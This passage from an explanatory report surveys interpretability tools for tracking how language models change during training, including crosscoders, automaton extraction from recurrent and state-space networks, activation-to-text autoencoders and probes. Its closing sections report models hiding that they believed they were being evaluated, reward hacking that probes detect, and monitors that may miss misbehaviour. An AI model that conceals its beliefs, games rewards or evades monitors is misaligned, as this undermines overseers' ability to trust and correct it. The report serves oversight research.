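| Step 100,000 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (1.2, 1.6) |

The feature is absent at step 500, appears by step 2,000 and is stronger at step 100,000. Its direction also turns by about 53 degrees, but the crosscoder still treats it as the same feature because the feature responds to the same words.

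Ge and colleagues tested whether the length of a feature's decoder vector is a good measure of how well a checkpoint represents that feature. They trained probes to detect when each feature was active and compared the probes' errors with the vector lengths. The average correlation was −0.87, so the probes tended to make fewer errors on features with longer vectors.

#### What the crosscoder found

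Some features existed in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when the directions of existing features also changed sharply. Before then, the loss fell quickly while the model learned how common each word is and which words tend to follow others. Wermter's tiny recurrent network also learned frequent answers first and learned to use context later, but the two studies are too different to establish a general rule.

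More complex features tended to appear later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Ge and colleagues also linked features to behaviour. In "the teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" and where they end. Removing a few dozen features destroyed the model's performance on such sentences, and keeping only a few dozen restored it.

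#### Changes after accuracy levels off

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders on only two or three checkpoints at a time. They chose the checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and changes in the activations. They studied three transformers with about a billion weights each, and measured how much each feature helped the model choose the correct verb form.

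This measure, the indirect effect, is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb when the feature's strength is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimated it from gradients, then divided its size at each checkpoint by the total for all three. The table gives the results for some features of their Pythia model, with the checkpoints identified by how many tokens the model had seen:

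| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on verb agreement passed 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about the same, but the model kept replacing features for particular word pieces with features for grammatical categories. Merrill and Tsilivis similarly found that the machines extracted from recurrent networks kept shrinking after accuracy reached 100 per cent.

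These shares do not show how large the effects are. Effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give the same shares as effects ten times larger, so a monitor should record the original values too. The shares also do not show whether a feature helps or harms, so they would not reveal a change from one to the other.

#### What features leave out

A list of features contains no transitions, so it can't be run as a machine to predict what the model will do after the next word. Comparing two lists also doesn't produce a distinguishing string. Elman's clusters had the same limitation. Measuring indirect effects helps by connecting a feature to the model's answers, but only on the sentences tested.

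Crosscoders are also better suited to studying a finished training run than to monitoring one in progress. The encoder combines activations from all the checkpoints, so adding a checkpoint means retraining the crosscoder. Ge and colleagues note that the memory and computation required grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and suggest developing a version that processes checkpoints as they arrive. For a model with a billion weights, Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on one A100 graphics processor takes 6 hours for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. They also found that features from early checkpoints were harder to interpret, much as half-trained recurrent networks are harder to turn into automata.

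It is unclear how reliable the features are. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams have produced different feature maps of the same model, and features that seemed precise often turned out to be vague. A monitor could instead follow the model's own neurons, which can be found without extra training. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a preliminary estimate by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, that about 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Mowshowitz considers this important but thinks some reactions to it were exaggerated. If the estimate is right, a monitor could track the same neurons throughout training, but would have to check whether their jobs had changed.

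### State-space models and other recurrent designs

Bayazit and colleagues describe their method as independent of architecture. It needs only activation vectors, so it should be possible to train a crosscoder on the hidden states of a recurrent network. The features might be more informative there than in a transformer. A transformer can use information from earlier positions through attention, so a vector from one position contains only part of the information available to it. In a recurrent network, the full hidden state, including the state of every layer and any LSTM cell states, contains all the information the network retains from earlier inputs.

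State-space models, such as Mamba, are a current family of recurrent designs that researchers also use for language. Their memory changes linearly at each step, which makes extraction by position misleading. Suppose a single unit starts at 0, reads 0s and 1s, and follows the rule

h' = 0.5h + x.

The latest symbol adds 1 or 0 to h, the one before it adds 0.5 or 0, the one before that 0.25 or 0, and so on. The 1,024 possible strings of ten symbols each lead to a different value. Dividing the range from 0 to 2 into eight equal cells gives a machine whose state records the last three symbols, and 16 cells give one whose state records the last four. Each finer grid produces a larger machine, even if the unit has learned nothing.

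The outputs determine which of these distinctions matter. If the network outputs "odd" whenever h is at least 1, its output depends only on the last symbol, and minimisation reduces every one of these machines to two states. So for a state-space model, the number of states before minimisation mainly reflects the grid, and the number after minimisation is more informative.

The 1,000-unit network of Jacobsson and colleagues also had a linear memory, so it is a useful early comparison for state-space language models. CrySSMEx could extract small, informative machines from this network because the algorithm splits regions according to the network's outputs rather than using a fixed grid. Extracting machines from a full state-space language model is harder because the model has many linear-memory layers with nonlinear processing between them, and in Mamba the update rule also depends on the input.

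Other evidence on these designs comes from small artificial tasks. Guilhot and colleagues found that Mamba's hidden dynamics hardly changed as it learned. Howe's linear-memory networks contained a correct parity rule but drifted on long strings. A monitor for a state-space language model should therefore examine both the memory and the layers that read it, and test the model on long inputs.

### What developers monitor now

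Large developers have moved away from trying to describe a whole network. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes catching misbehaviour during training and use, and finding its causes.

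The change is partly because a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more important to examine activations directly.

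#### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for describing a language model's activations in ordinary language. It uses two copies of the model, one that learns to turn an activation vector into a written description and another that learns to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description must contain information about the vector.

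Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. The descriptions are much easier to read than a large automaton, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that they are true, because the two copies could in principle develop a code that works for them but misleads a human reader.

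#### Looking for one kind of behaviour

A probe can be useful when developers already know what they want to detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The researchers found an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and their probes can detect it in real time.

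Saphra and Lopez's criticism of probes doesn't rule out this use, because the aim is to flag individual cases of cheating rather than to measure how much the model has learned. But a probe trained at one checkpoint may become less accurate later. Ge and colleagues found that features kept changing direction throughout training, so developers should retest their probes on new examples from later checkpoints.

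#### Deciding whether to continue a training run

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a routine closer to repeated extraction in purpose, though not in method. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at different training steps. It uses the results to investigate causes and help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. The flags can show that a problem is growing, but not what has changed inside the model. OpenAI also acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

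Outside groups are also beginning to examine training. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, will study selected training checkpoints, partly to learn whether training gave the models an incentive to undermine their developers' safeguards.
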